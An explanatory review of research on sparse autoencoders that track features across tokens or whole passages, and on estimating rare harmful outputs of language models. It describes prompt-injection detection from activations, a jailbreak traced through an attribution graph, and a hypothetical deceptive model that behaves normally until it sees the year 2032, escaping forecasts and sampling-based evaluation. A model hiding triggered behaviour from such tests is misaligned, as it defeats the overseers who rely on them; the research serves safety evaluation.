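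The slow latents were still useful as a group. The researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the subject at each token. On Gemma, the classifier scored 0.80 using the slowest 1 percent of latents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.52 using the same number of randomly chosen latents from a standard SAE. When the classifier could use every latent, the cruder method of averaging a standard SAE's latents over time, with λ fixed at 0.9, scored 0.91 against 0.83 for the new design, although reconstruction from those averages was poor. Learned timescales have the advantage of concentrating the information in a few latents.

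The study also included a safety test based on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents' work, some containing an injection that the agent had not carried out. They trained a classifier on the dictionary's values at the end of the untrusted text and applied it, unchanged, up to 350 tokens later. With standard latents, detection accuracy started at 94 to 97 percent but fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow latents remained informative.

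The states probably did not preserve the signal for that long. Even with a coefficient of 0.918, a firing shrinks by a factor of about ten trillion over 350 tokens. Unless some of the slow latents last far longer than the published examples, they must have fired again on the later text. This may have happened because the monitoring model's activations still reflected the injection, or because the agent wrote differently after an attack, for example by mentioning the suspicious instruction. Testing the same later text with and without the injection would distinguish these explanations.

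### A feature that appears once, late in the text

All three designs reward some form of continuity, which a feature that depends on distant evidence may not have. The earlier example, a feature that fires when a command contradicts an instruction on the first page, might be active on only one token, thousands of tokens after that instruction.

In a Temporal SAE, the contrastive loss discourages the reserved block from learning such a feature. Suppose four reserved latents are equally active on two neighbouring tokens, which gives a similarity of 1. If a fifth latent fires just as strongly, but on only one of the tokens, the similarity falls to 0.89. A latent in the free block can still learn the feature, but the contrastive loss does not help it do so.

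In a Persistent SAE, it would get a latent with a coefficient λ near zero, which works like a standard latent. A slow latent could not carry the early cue forward either. After *k* further tokens, a single firing of strength 1 leaves (1 − λ)λ^k in the state. For k = 1,000, even the best choice of λ leaves less than 0.04 percent of the original strength. A higher λ makes the memory longer but makes the state respond less to any single token.

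Temporal Feature Analysis covers the longest context, because its attention step can draw on every earlier token. But it mainly reuses what those tokens already contained, and here the contradiction does not exist until the command appears. Because its weights are learned, the attention step could in principle learn to predict a particular later feature from a particular cue, given enough examples of the two together. Otherwise the feature ends up in the new part, which is an ordinary SAE. Removing the predictable context might leave that SAE more room for rare features, although splitting common features could still reduce the loss more than learning rare ones.

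These dictionaries are more likely to learn a feature that starts late and then lasts. If a model starts representing at token 3,000 that it is in a test, and continues for the next 1,000 tokens, the feature changes between only one pair of neighbouring tokens in about 1,000. A smoothness loss hardly penalises that, and a predictable part could continue to represent the feature once it has appeared. The dictionary would still need training text in which the change occurs.

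The published experiments stop well short of such distances.

| Design | How far back it links tokens | Lengths in the experiments, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Every earlier token in the stretch | 500 for the correlations and graph walks, 350 for conversations |
| Temporal SAE | 1 token, or fewer than 25 in the variant | Last 20 of each exam question for the classifiers |
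| Persistent SAE | A half-life of about 8 tokens in the slowest published example | 256 in the main training runs, 32 to 512 in a comparison, up to 1,024 for persistence, 350 after an injection |

Dictionaries that use token order still need longer training text, because a 256-token stretch never includes both an instruction on the first page and a command that comes much later. With longer stretches, researchers could place a cue anywhere from 10 to 10,000 tokens before the token it affects and find the distance at which a latent stops responding to the cue.

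## Dictionaries trained on the average of a whole passage

Temporal SAEs encourage some latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. A more direct way to find passage-level features is to average the activations over a passage before training the dictionary. This preserves properties of the whole passage, while details of single tokens largely cancel out. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their dictionaries describe passages better than ordinary ones do, but averaging also hides features that appear briefly.

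### One set of latents per turn

An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active latents at every token, so a 1,000-token reply with 128 active latents per token gives 128,000 activations to interpret. When Anthropic presented the work of Der and colleagues in June 2026, it listed this volume as a practical problem for people who use latents to study worrying transcripts.

Der and colleagues average over one turn of a conversation, meaning a single message from the user or the chatbot. If the turn has T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T, the SAE's input is

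x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

The average, x̄, has the same number of entries as a single activation, so the SAE and its training code need no changes. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x̄, and the dictionary represents each turn with about 128 latents, regardless of its length.

The researchers trained a turn-averaged SAE with 32,768 latents on about 1.58 million chatbot replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using a layer about 70 percent of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE of the same size on the 266 million tokens in those replies, an average of about 168 tokens per reply.

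The last token's activation could also be a good summary of a passage, because language models sometimes gather information about a sentence at its full stop. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared this with averaging, without an SAE, in a method for finding the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one set of failed runs, the method picked the right step 39.15 percent of the time with averages and 29.10 percent with last tokens. Averages did as well or better on every test set.

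### Describing a turn and identifying it

To test how well latents describe a reply, Der and colleagues had Claude summarise 2,000 held-out replies under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then saw each summary with two equally long lists of latent labels and chose the list that described the reply more completely. An ordinary SAE has no single list for a whole reply, so the researchers made two, one ranking its latents by their highest activation on any token and the other by their total activation.

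The turn-averaged latents won an average of 87.9 percent of their comparisons against four alternatives, two of which came from a nested design that did badly on this test. They won 79.7 percent against the ordinary latents with the highest single activations.

The ranking reversed when the judge was given one list of labels and ten texts and had to find the text the labels described. It chose correctly 95.0 percent of the time with labels from the ordinary latents with the highest activations, but 73.9 percent of the time with labels from the turn-averaged latents. A reply is easiest to tell from nine others by its most distinctive details, and averaging removes many of them. For someone looking for rare concepts, this loss may matter more than the better descriptions.

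The advantage in description also depends on how the judge is set up. When Der and colleagues wrote the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, the turn-averaged latents won 49.1 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They won between 62.7 and 83.1 percent in three other set-ups, so the researchers concluded that the judge was unreliable when its answer was begun this way. The turn-averaged latents also scored slightly higher on a numerical measure of how closely the labels matched the summaries.

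For a 351-token outline of a blog post on car safety, the turn-averaged SAE had active latents whose labels described automotive advice and regulatory compliance. The ordinary SAE's list included labels for the structure of outlines and for forms of the word "design", but none for cars. Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear.

### Long documents and a 14-turn conversation

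A turn-averaged SAE can process a passage of any length. Der and colleagues tried theirs on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of an average training example, and averaged the activations over each whole document.

On a 26,920-token financial document, the ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs both had active latents for investment advice, but only the turn-averaged SAE had one for macroeconomics. On a 30,023-token paper about drawing realistic grass, only the turn-averaged SAE had latents for computer graphics. It also had a latent for video game tips and lore, which fits the paper only loosely.

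The researchers selected these two documents from about 50, so the examples do not show how often the method works. Both examples also concern broad topics, which influence the activations throughout a document, so they do not test whether the SAE can represent a connection between two distant passages.

A 14-turn conversation comes closer to that problem. The chatbot first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. To find out why, Der and colleagues built an attribution graph, a diagram in which each node is an active latent and each connection estimates how much one latent contributes to another or to the output. Such graphs normally have separate nodes for each token. With SAEs on four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would then need about 128,000 nodes, but only about 5,000 if each turn has one set of latents.

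The full graph of the 14-turn conversation had 7,239 nodes, which automatic pruning cut to about 1,300. The researchers followed the strongest connections back from the nonsense and found a latent for prompts that try to override an AI's safety rules. That latent depended on latents for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they did the same with ordinary latents, they found none for adversarial prompts. They instead found latents for chemical names and the data format JSON, which did not explain the nonsense.

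This evidence comes from one 14-turn conversation, and Der and colleagues partly assembled its graph by hand. Ordinary training does not always miss adversarial prompts. The ordinary SAE from their main experiments, on layer 19, had several latents for jailbreaks, including one for jailbreak personas in harmful role-play prompts. For the graph, they trained new SAEs on layers 6, 11, 16 and 21, so the difference in the 14-turn case may come from the choice of layers or from chance.

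Turn-averaged latents showed no clear advantage in accuracy in a more systematic test. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each concerned one paragraph. With every question, the graph attributed more of the output to the relevant paragraph than it did with a neutral question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged latents and 0.4 to 1.9 with ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers changed a latent's activity and measured the effect on others. The graphs with ordinary latents predicted these effects better. Averaging makes the graphs much easier to read but somewhat less precise.

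### What averaging hides

Consider a turn of 1,000 tokens with two features. One is brief, firing at strength 20 on a single token. The other is steady, firing at strength 0.5 on every token. Their contributions to the average are

brief: 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02

steady: 0.5 × 1,000/1,000 = 0.5

The brief feature is 40 times as strong as the steady one where it fires, but only a twenty-fifth as strong in the average. The encoder has room for about 128 latents per turn, so it will probably leave out the brief feature.

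Averaging also changes which features are worth learning. In ordinary training, a dictionary without a latent for the brief feature has a squared error of 20² = 400 on one token in 1,000, which adds 0.4 to the average error per token. Omitting the steady feature adds 0.5² = 0.25, so learning the brief feature helps slightly more. In turn-averaged training, omitting the brief feature adds only 0.02² = 0.0004, while omitting the steady feature still adds 0.25. Learning the steady feature therefore reduces the error 625 times as much as learning the brief one.

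The same arithmetic explains why averaging reveals weak features that persist. Suppose everything else in the activation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each feature's direction. On a single token, a strength of 0.5 is half a standard deviation and easy to miss. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 1,000 tokens reduces its standard deviation to about 0.03. The steady feature is then about 16 standard deviations above zero, while the brief one has fallen from 20 standard deviations to about 0.6. In practice, neighbouring activations are correlated, so averaging removes less noise than this.

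How much a brief feature suffers depends on the length of the passage.

| Tokens averaged | Feature at strength 20 on one token | Feature at strength 0.5 on every token |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 168 (average turn in the training data) | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 26,920 (the financial document) | 0.0007 | 0.5 |

With these strengths, the brief feature contributes more than the steady one only in passages shorter than 40 tokens. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes the same dilution in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. An embedding is roughly a weighted average of the sentences in a document, with weights that sum to one, so each sentence tends to count for less as the document grows.

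In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens, which is equivalent to applying the probe to the average activation. It missed 13.7 percent of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99.1 percent of such requests inside very long prompts.

Averaging also does not help with passage-level features that are rare across conversations, because it adds no conversations to the sample. If a persona appears in one turn in a million, a sample of 1.58 million independent turns has a 21 percent chance of lacking it. Even if the persona does appear, it has to compete with more common ones for a latent. Some training procedures also remove latents that rarely fire. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), an earlier study, trained 256 latents on averaged activations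 from GPT-2 Medium and gave new weights to any that fired on fewer than 0.5 percent of examples.

### A nested dictionary for both kinds of feature

Der and colleagues tried to keep both passage-level features and the details of single tokens in one dictionary. Their nested SAE assigns half of its 32,768 latents to an inner group. The loss has two parts:

loss = (sum over tokens of ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²) + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

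The first part trains all the latents to reconstruct each token's activation, as in an ordinary SAE. The second trains the inner group to reconstruct the turn's average by itself. The researchers set α to 1, which balanced the two parts.

They also tried two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's difference from it. But changing a turn-averaged latent shifts every token in the turn equally and leaves the differences the same, so an attribution graph cannot show how the latents of one SAE affect those of the other.

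The table shows the reconstruction errors, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as outputting only zeros. In the last two columns, the ordinary and nested latents are ranked by total activation.

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Right text identified | Comparisons won on description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 | 87.0% | 60.2% |
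| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Two separate SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 | – | – |

The nested SAE's reconstruction error was close to that of the turn-averaged SAE on averages and to that of the ordinary SAE on tokens. But its labels were worse than the turn-averaged SAE's, both for describing a reply and for identifying it. They did even worse when its latents were ranked by their highest activation, winning only 3.4 percent of comparisons.

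One reason is that about 99 percent of the latents on its list came from the inner group. The list therefore worked like one from a turn-averaged SAE half the size, and the details captured by the outer group hardly appeared on it. Der and colleagues ranked the two groups together. Listing them separately might give a fairer picture of what the dictionary contains and would let readers check the outer list for brief features.

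The nested SAE did best in attribution graphs, where more of the paths from the input to the output ran through its latents, and fewer through reconstruction errors, than with either of the other two designs. It is still doubtful that this design helps with rare concepts, because it leaves only half of the latents for details. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies, halving the number of live latents doubles how often a concept must occur to get its own latent.

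### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

Averaging also works on text that has no turns. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut documents from the Pile into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the average activation of each chunk. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, dictionaries of 65,536 latents and one billion tokens of text.

They compared two training targets. In the Mean-Chunk design, the SAE reconstructs the average it receives, as in the turn-averaged method. In the Cross-Chunk design, it receives the average of one chunk and predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and f is the SAE, the errors to minimise are

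Mean-Chunk: ‖μ_A − f(μ_A)‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½(‖μ_B − f(μ_A)‖² + ‖μ_A − f(μ_B)‖²)

The second target is needed because an average still contains traces of particular words and formatting, and training rewards a Mean-Chunk SAE for reconstructing them. Neighbouring chunks usually share a subject but not wording, so predicting one from the other rewards latents that represent the subject. A conventional neural network given the same prediction task explained about 68 percent of the variance in the neighbouring average, so neighbouring chunks have a lot in common.

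To see what the latents represent, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each dictionary. For each latent, a language model read ten texts that strongly activated it, all from different documents. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function and no rule about wording or formatting was enough to explain the pattern. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8 percent of the sampled latents counted as high-level, compared with 17.2 percent in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same text.

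This is good evidence that averaging changes what a dictionary learns, but the score does not measure coverage. Names of people and places count as surface patterns, so a latent that responds only to the name of one London borough would fail. A dictionary could score higher by having fewer latents for rare, specific things.

The Cross-Chunk dictionary was best at finding related text. The task was to take one chunk and find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length, with very few words in common. The dictionary ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for a Temporal SAE.

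Predicting the neighbouring chunk is even worse than plain averaging for finding brief features. If a feature appears in one chunk and doesn't help predict the next, a latent for it cannot reduce the prediction error, however strong the feature is. Wang and colleagues also tried a Joint-Chunk design that combines the two targets, which gives such a feature at least some chance of getting a latent.

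### Backtracking without the word "wait"

A latent that seems to represent backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, may respond only to the word "wait". It would then fire on a request to wait by the entrance and miss a change of plan expressed in other words.

Wang and colleagues tested this with generated passages that contained backtracking or one of four other kinds of reasoning, such as planning. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose the single latent in each dictionary that best detected it, and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's threshold so that it fired on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. Then they had a language model rewrite the test passages to keep the reasoning but remove its usual words.

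The Mean-Chunk latent detected backtracking in 66 percent of the rewritten passages. The latents from the BatchTopK and Temporal dictionaries each detected it in fewer than 5 percent.

The test was designed to be harder for the token-level dictionaries. The rewriting removed the words that had activated their chosen latents, along with direct equivalents, but no comparable step targeted the chunk-level latents. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the harder test is more relevant because people often want to find reasoning that lacks obvious cue words. That is reasonable, but the result concerns only one latent per dictionary, and several ordinary latents together might have done better.

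A broader score gives equal weight to detecting reasoning without the cue words and ignoring passages that contain the words but not the reasoning. Across all five kinds of reasoning, three versions of the Joint-Chunk design scored 59.2 to 64.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for BatchTopK and 25.9 percent for the Temporal SAE. Averaging therefore seems to reduce dependence on particular words, even if the figures for backtracking overstate the difference.

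For rare concepts, this could help with labels that are too narrow or too closely tied to one phrase. But the reasoning in this test's passages spanned at least two chunks of 128 tokens, so the feature could appear in many tokens. A change of plan expressed in one short sentence would be much harder to detect from an average.

### Evidence from before the passage

Wang and colleagues ran the model on each chunk separately and restarted its position count every time, so no activation could depend on more than 511 earlier tokens. A distant-evidence feature that needs an instruction from 1,000 tokens back was absent from the data. The Cross-Chunk target makes the SAE predict a neighbouring chunk, but the model still processes the two chunks separately.

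Averaging does not require such short contexts. Researchers can run the model on a whole conversation and average only the activations of the last turn, which reflect everything before it. If the model represents that the user is contradicting an earlier instruction, the average will preserve this when the representation lasts throughout the reply, but will mostly hide it when it appears on only one token.

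Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, train an SAE that represents one step of a chain of reasoning with a few latents. Its encoder and decoder also receive the question and all previous steps. When the decoder generates the current step, it can copy anything already stated from this earlier text, so the sparsity penalty pushes the latents to hold only what the step adds.

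Simple classifiers could predict some properties of a step from these latents. On school mathematics problems, classifiers using the version based on Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted whether a step was correct with 78.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for ordinary latents combined over the step and 70.5 percent for a naive baseline. On a harder set of problems, the ordinary latents did better, at 86.9 percent compared with 82.7 percent. The largest improvements were in predicting a step's length and first word, which is less surprising because the decoder needs that information to write the step.

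This design avoids the dilution of averaging, and in principle it can work even when the relevant evidence is far back in the text. A command that contradicts an instruction on the first page is hard to predict from the earlier text, so the latents would have to carry it even if it appeared only once. But they could do so by encoding the command's wording, without having a latent for the contradiction. Yang and colleagues also trained the encoder and decoder for this task, starting from small existing language models, so the latents may describe what those trained models compute, which could differ from what the model that wrote the reasoning computes.

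## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs when no test has shown it

Tests of a model's behaviour miss rare failures just as samples of text miss rare features. Suppose a model does something harmful on one query in 10 million. By the sampling formula, the chance that 10,000 tests never show it is 0.999, yet a billion queries would produce it about 100 times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At this rate, that would mean about 250 harmful replies daily.

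Since 2024, several groups have tried to estimate the rate of a behaviour that has not yet appeared in any test. Their methods work without identifying the feature responsible, but they rely on assumptions about cases that nobody has observed.

### Why counting failures is not enough

The obvious estimate is the sample mean, the number of failures divided by the number of tests *n*. It is either zero or at least 1/*n*. If the true rate is one in 10 million, 10,000 tests give an estimate of zero 99.9 percent of the time. Otherwise they almost always give one in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but a single set of tests this size doesn't give a useful figure.

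When n tests produce no failures, the sampling formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 tests the limit is three in 10,000, so finding no failures is compatible with anything from zero to about 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a property that each output either has or lacks, the task is to estimate the probability of that property when it is too small to measure by random sampling. One motivation is that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

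### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested small language models with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random inputs. Each model always output its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The behaviour they studied was outputting one particular token, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution.

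They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the change. If *p*(x) is the probability of input *x* under the original distribution and *q*(x) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from *n* inputs is

estimate = (1/n) × [sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that produce the behaviour]

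Suppose the behaviour occurs on every input that begins with a certain word and on no others, and one input in a million begins with that word. If the proposal begins half its inputs with that word and changes nothing else, each of those inputs gets a weight of 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 samples produce the behaviour, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

The hard part is finding a good proposal. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to find which tokens push the model towards the target output, and samples those tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, favouring inputs that are closer to producing the target. If the behaviour also occurs on a kind of input that the proposal rarely generates, the estimate will usually be too low.

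Activation extrapolation estimates how often a behaviour occurs without searching for an input that produces it. In the simplest version, researchers run ordinary inputs and record how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. They treat these gaps as normally distributed and calculate how often the gap would close. If the target is 12 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it has to gain six standard deviations, which would happen about once in a billion inputs. But the estimate is very sensitive to the fit, because a standard deviation 5 percent larger would make the probability more than five times as high.

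A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation near the model's output into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so *n* real activations give *n*² combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the original activations did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

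Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. This disappointed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton worked, which had hoped that studying a model's internals would work better than searching for inputs. A reply in the 2025 forum discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* called the result negative for ARC's agenda, but not conclusive.

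### Rare regions of activation space

The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton's measure becomes infinite when a method estimates zero, which importance sampling often does for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

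In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu proposed a measure that stays finite at zero, and a new method that works entirely with activations. The method first fits a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does, to the activations that ordinary inputs produce just before the model's output. It then calculates *s* for each activation by subtracting the highest score among the other tokens from the target token's score. The model chooses the target when *s* is above zero.

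Instead of waiting for such an activation, the method approaches the region in stages with thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last threshold)

Multilevel splitting discards the activations below a threshold at each stage and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, so that they spread out over the remaining region. If half the activations pass each stage, 30 stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

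Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. That may be the right choice for a safety test, but it means a method can score well by overestimating rather than by being accurate.

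The true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The new method may also reach activations that don't correspond to any text, a problem that searching for inputs avoids. Its estimate describes a fitted distribution, whose tail may differ from that of the model's real activations. All these experiments used random inputs, single output tokens and models with at most four layers.

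### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A thousand queries that all produced safe replies may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones help predict what replies a larger set of queries would produce.

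The method first stretches the scale, converting each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set the share equal to 1/n, which gives

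Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*. Converting it back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries:

highest p ≈ e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability would be about one in 460 among 10,000 queries, one in 60 among 100,000 and one in 15 among a million.

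Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 versions of Claude, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for sets up to 1,000 times larger. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing a specific sentence or keyword, because they could calculate its probability without generating thousands of replies.

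For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, not just the riskiest. The table converts the methods' average errors into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
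| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |

An error of a factor of 47 is less serious than it sounds, because these probabilities can span many orders of magnitude. Of the method's forecasts of the highest probability, 72 percent were within a factor of ten and 34 percent were too low, whereas the log-normal method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time.

A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 system prompts. Estimates of the highest probability of choosing the harmful action were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. On questions where that probability had stayed below 50 percent throughout the evaluation, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was smaller in this harder case, which is closer to a developer's situation before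 release.

Real deployments require extrapolating much further than Jones and colleagues could check. Going from 1,000 queries to a single day of ChatGPT's messages is a 2.5-million-fold increase. They think the method could extend that far, since the line on the graph would only need to be somewhat longer. But their case for the Gumbel pattern rests on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the line could bend outside the range they tested.

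### Using an unsafe copy of the model

To forecast harmful replies in general in this way, rather than one sentence or keyword, researchers need each query's elicitation probability, which may take thousands of replies to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five chatbots without attempting a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

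Their less compute-intensive method is importance sampling, with a steered version of the same model as the proposal. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations, in this case one that makes harmful replies more likely. For harmful requests, the vector comes from the refusal direction, which Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild from latents. The researchers generate replies with the steered model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

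That weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the steered model makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more likely, the weight is about 1/14,000. When weights vary this much, a few replies can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by mixing the two models' predictions and by switching back to the original model after the first part of a reply, since tokens from the original model have a ratio of 1. They choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

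The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, down to five in a trillion, but they could not check these against plain sampling, which used only 10,000 replies per request.

Newer methods reach rarer events. In September 2026 Yang, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the proposal by changing the model's weights. Training rewards the model for moving towards the event, while a penalty keeps its predictions close to the original ones. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output, so they could calculate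 accurate reference probabilities from the model's next-token predictions. For such events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

The method from Liu and colleagues, published in October, needs no proposal. It generates many replies at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, for example by the model's activations. It then copies replies in groups that have few and removes some from crowded groups, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If one unfinished reply with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 0.001. Adding up the final weights of the harmful replies gives an estimate that is correct on average, however the researchers chose the groups. The estimate is more precise when the groups separate replies that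 are likely to become harmful from those that are not.

### What the estimates depend on

All these methods need a definition of the behaviour in advance, such as a token, a keyword or the verdict of another language model acting as a judge. They can't estimate how often a behaviour occurs if nobody thought to define it. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge does not detect.

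The test queries must also resemble those the model will receive in use, and even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a whole topic. Using estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings, the researchers could predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent well, but the same chatbot had written both groups. Jones and colleagues also tested only larger numbers of the same kind of query.

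Forecasting also assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the most dangerous ones. A behaviour with a single unusual trigger breaks this assumption. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Suppose one query in 10 million contains such a trigger and almost always produces the behaviour. An evaluation with 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain no trigger, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities all come from ordinary queries. If the highest is 10⁻¹² among 100 queries and 10⁻¹¹ among 1,000, the extreme-value formula predicts a highest probability of about two in 100 million among 10 million queries, but the true value is close to 1. A model without the trigger would have produced the same ten values, so fitting them better could not reveal the difference.

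Extrapolating from activations fails for a similar reason. Suppose the trigger occurs in one query in 10 million and activates a feature that moves the activation 20 units in a direction where ordinary inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary inputs would put the probability of such a movement at about 10⁻⁸⁹ instead of 10⁻⁷. A distribution with a heavier tail would give a higher probability, but the sample would contain no evidence of how heavy the tail should be.

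Importance sampling could give the right answer if its proposal included the trigger, but the search for a proposal usually relies on partial progress, such as inputs that make the target output slightly more likely. A model that reacts to 2032 but not at all to 2031 gives the search no partial progress to follow. Checking the weights of the sampled cases does not solve this because, as Yang and colleagues point out, those weights cannot show whether the proposal has missed other routes to the same event. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) objects more broadly that there may be too many possible inputs for any search to be thorough enough.

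An estimate that is correct for the test distribution can become outdated as queries change. Few queries today would convince a model that it is 2032, but in 2032 most of them might. If that belief triggers a behaviour, the low probability estimated today could be useless as a guide to the later risk.

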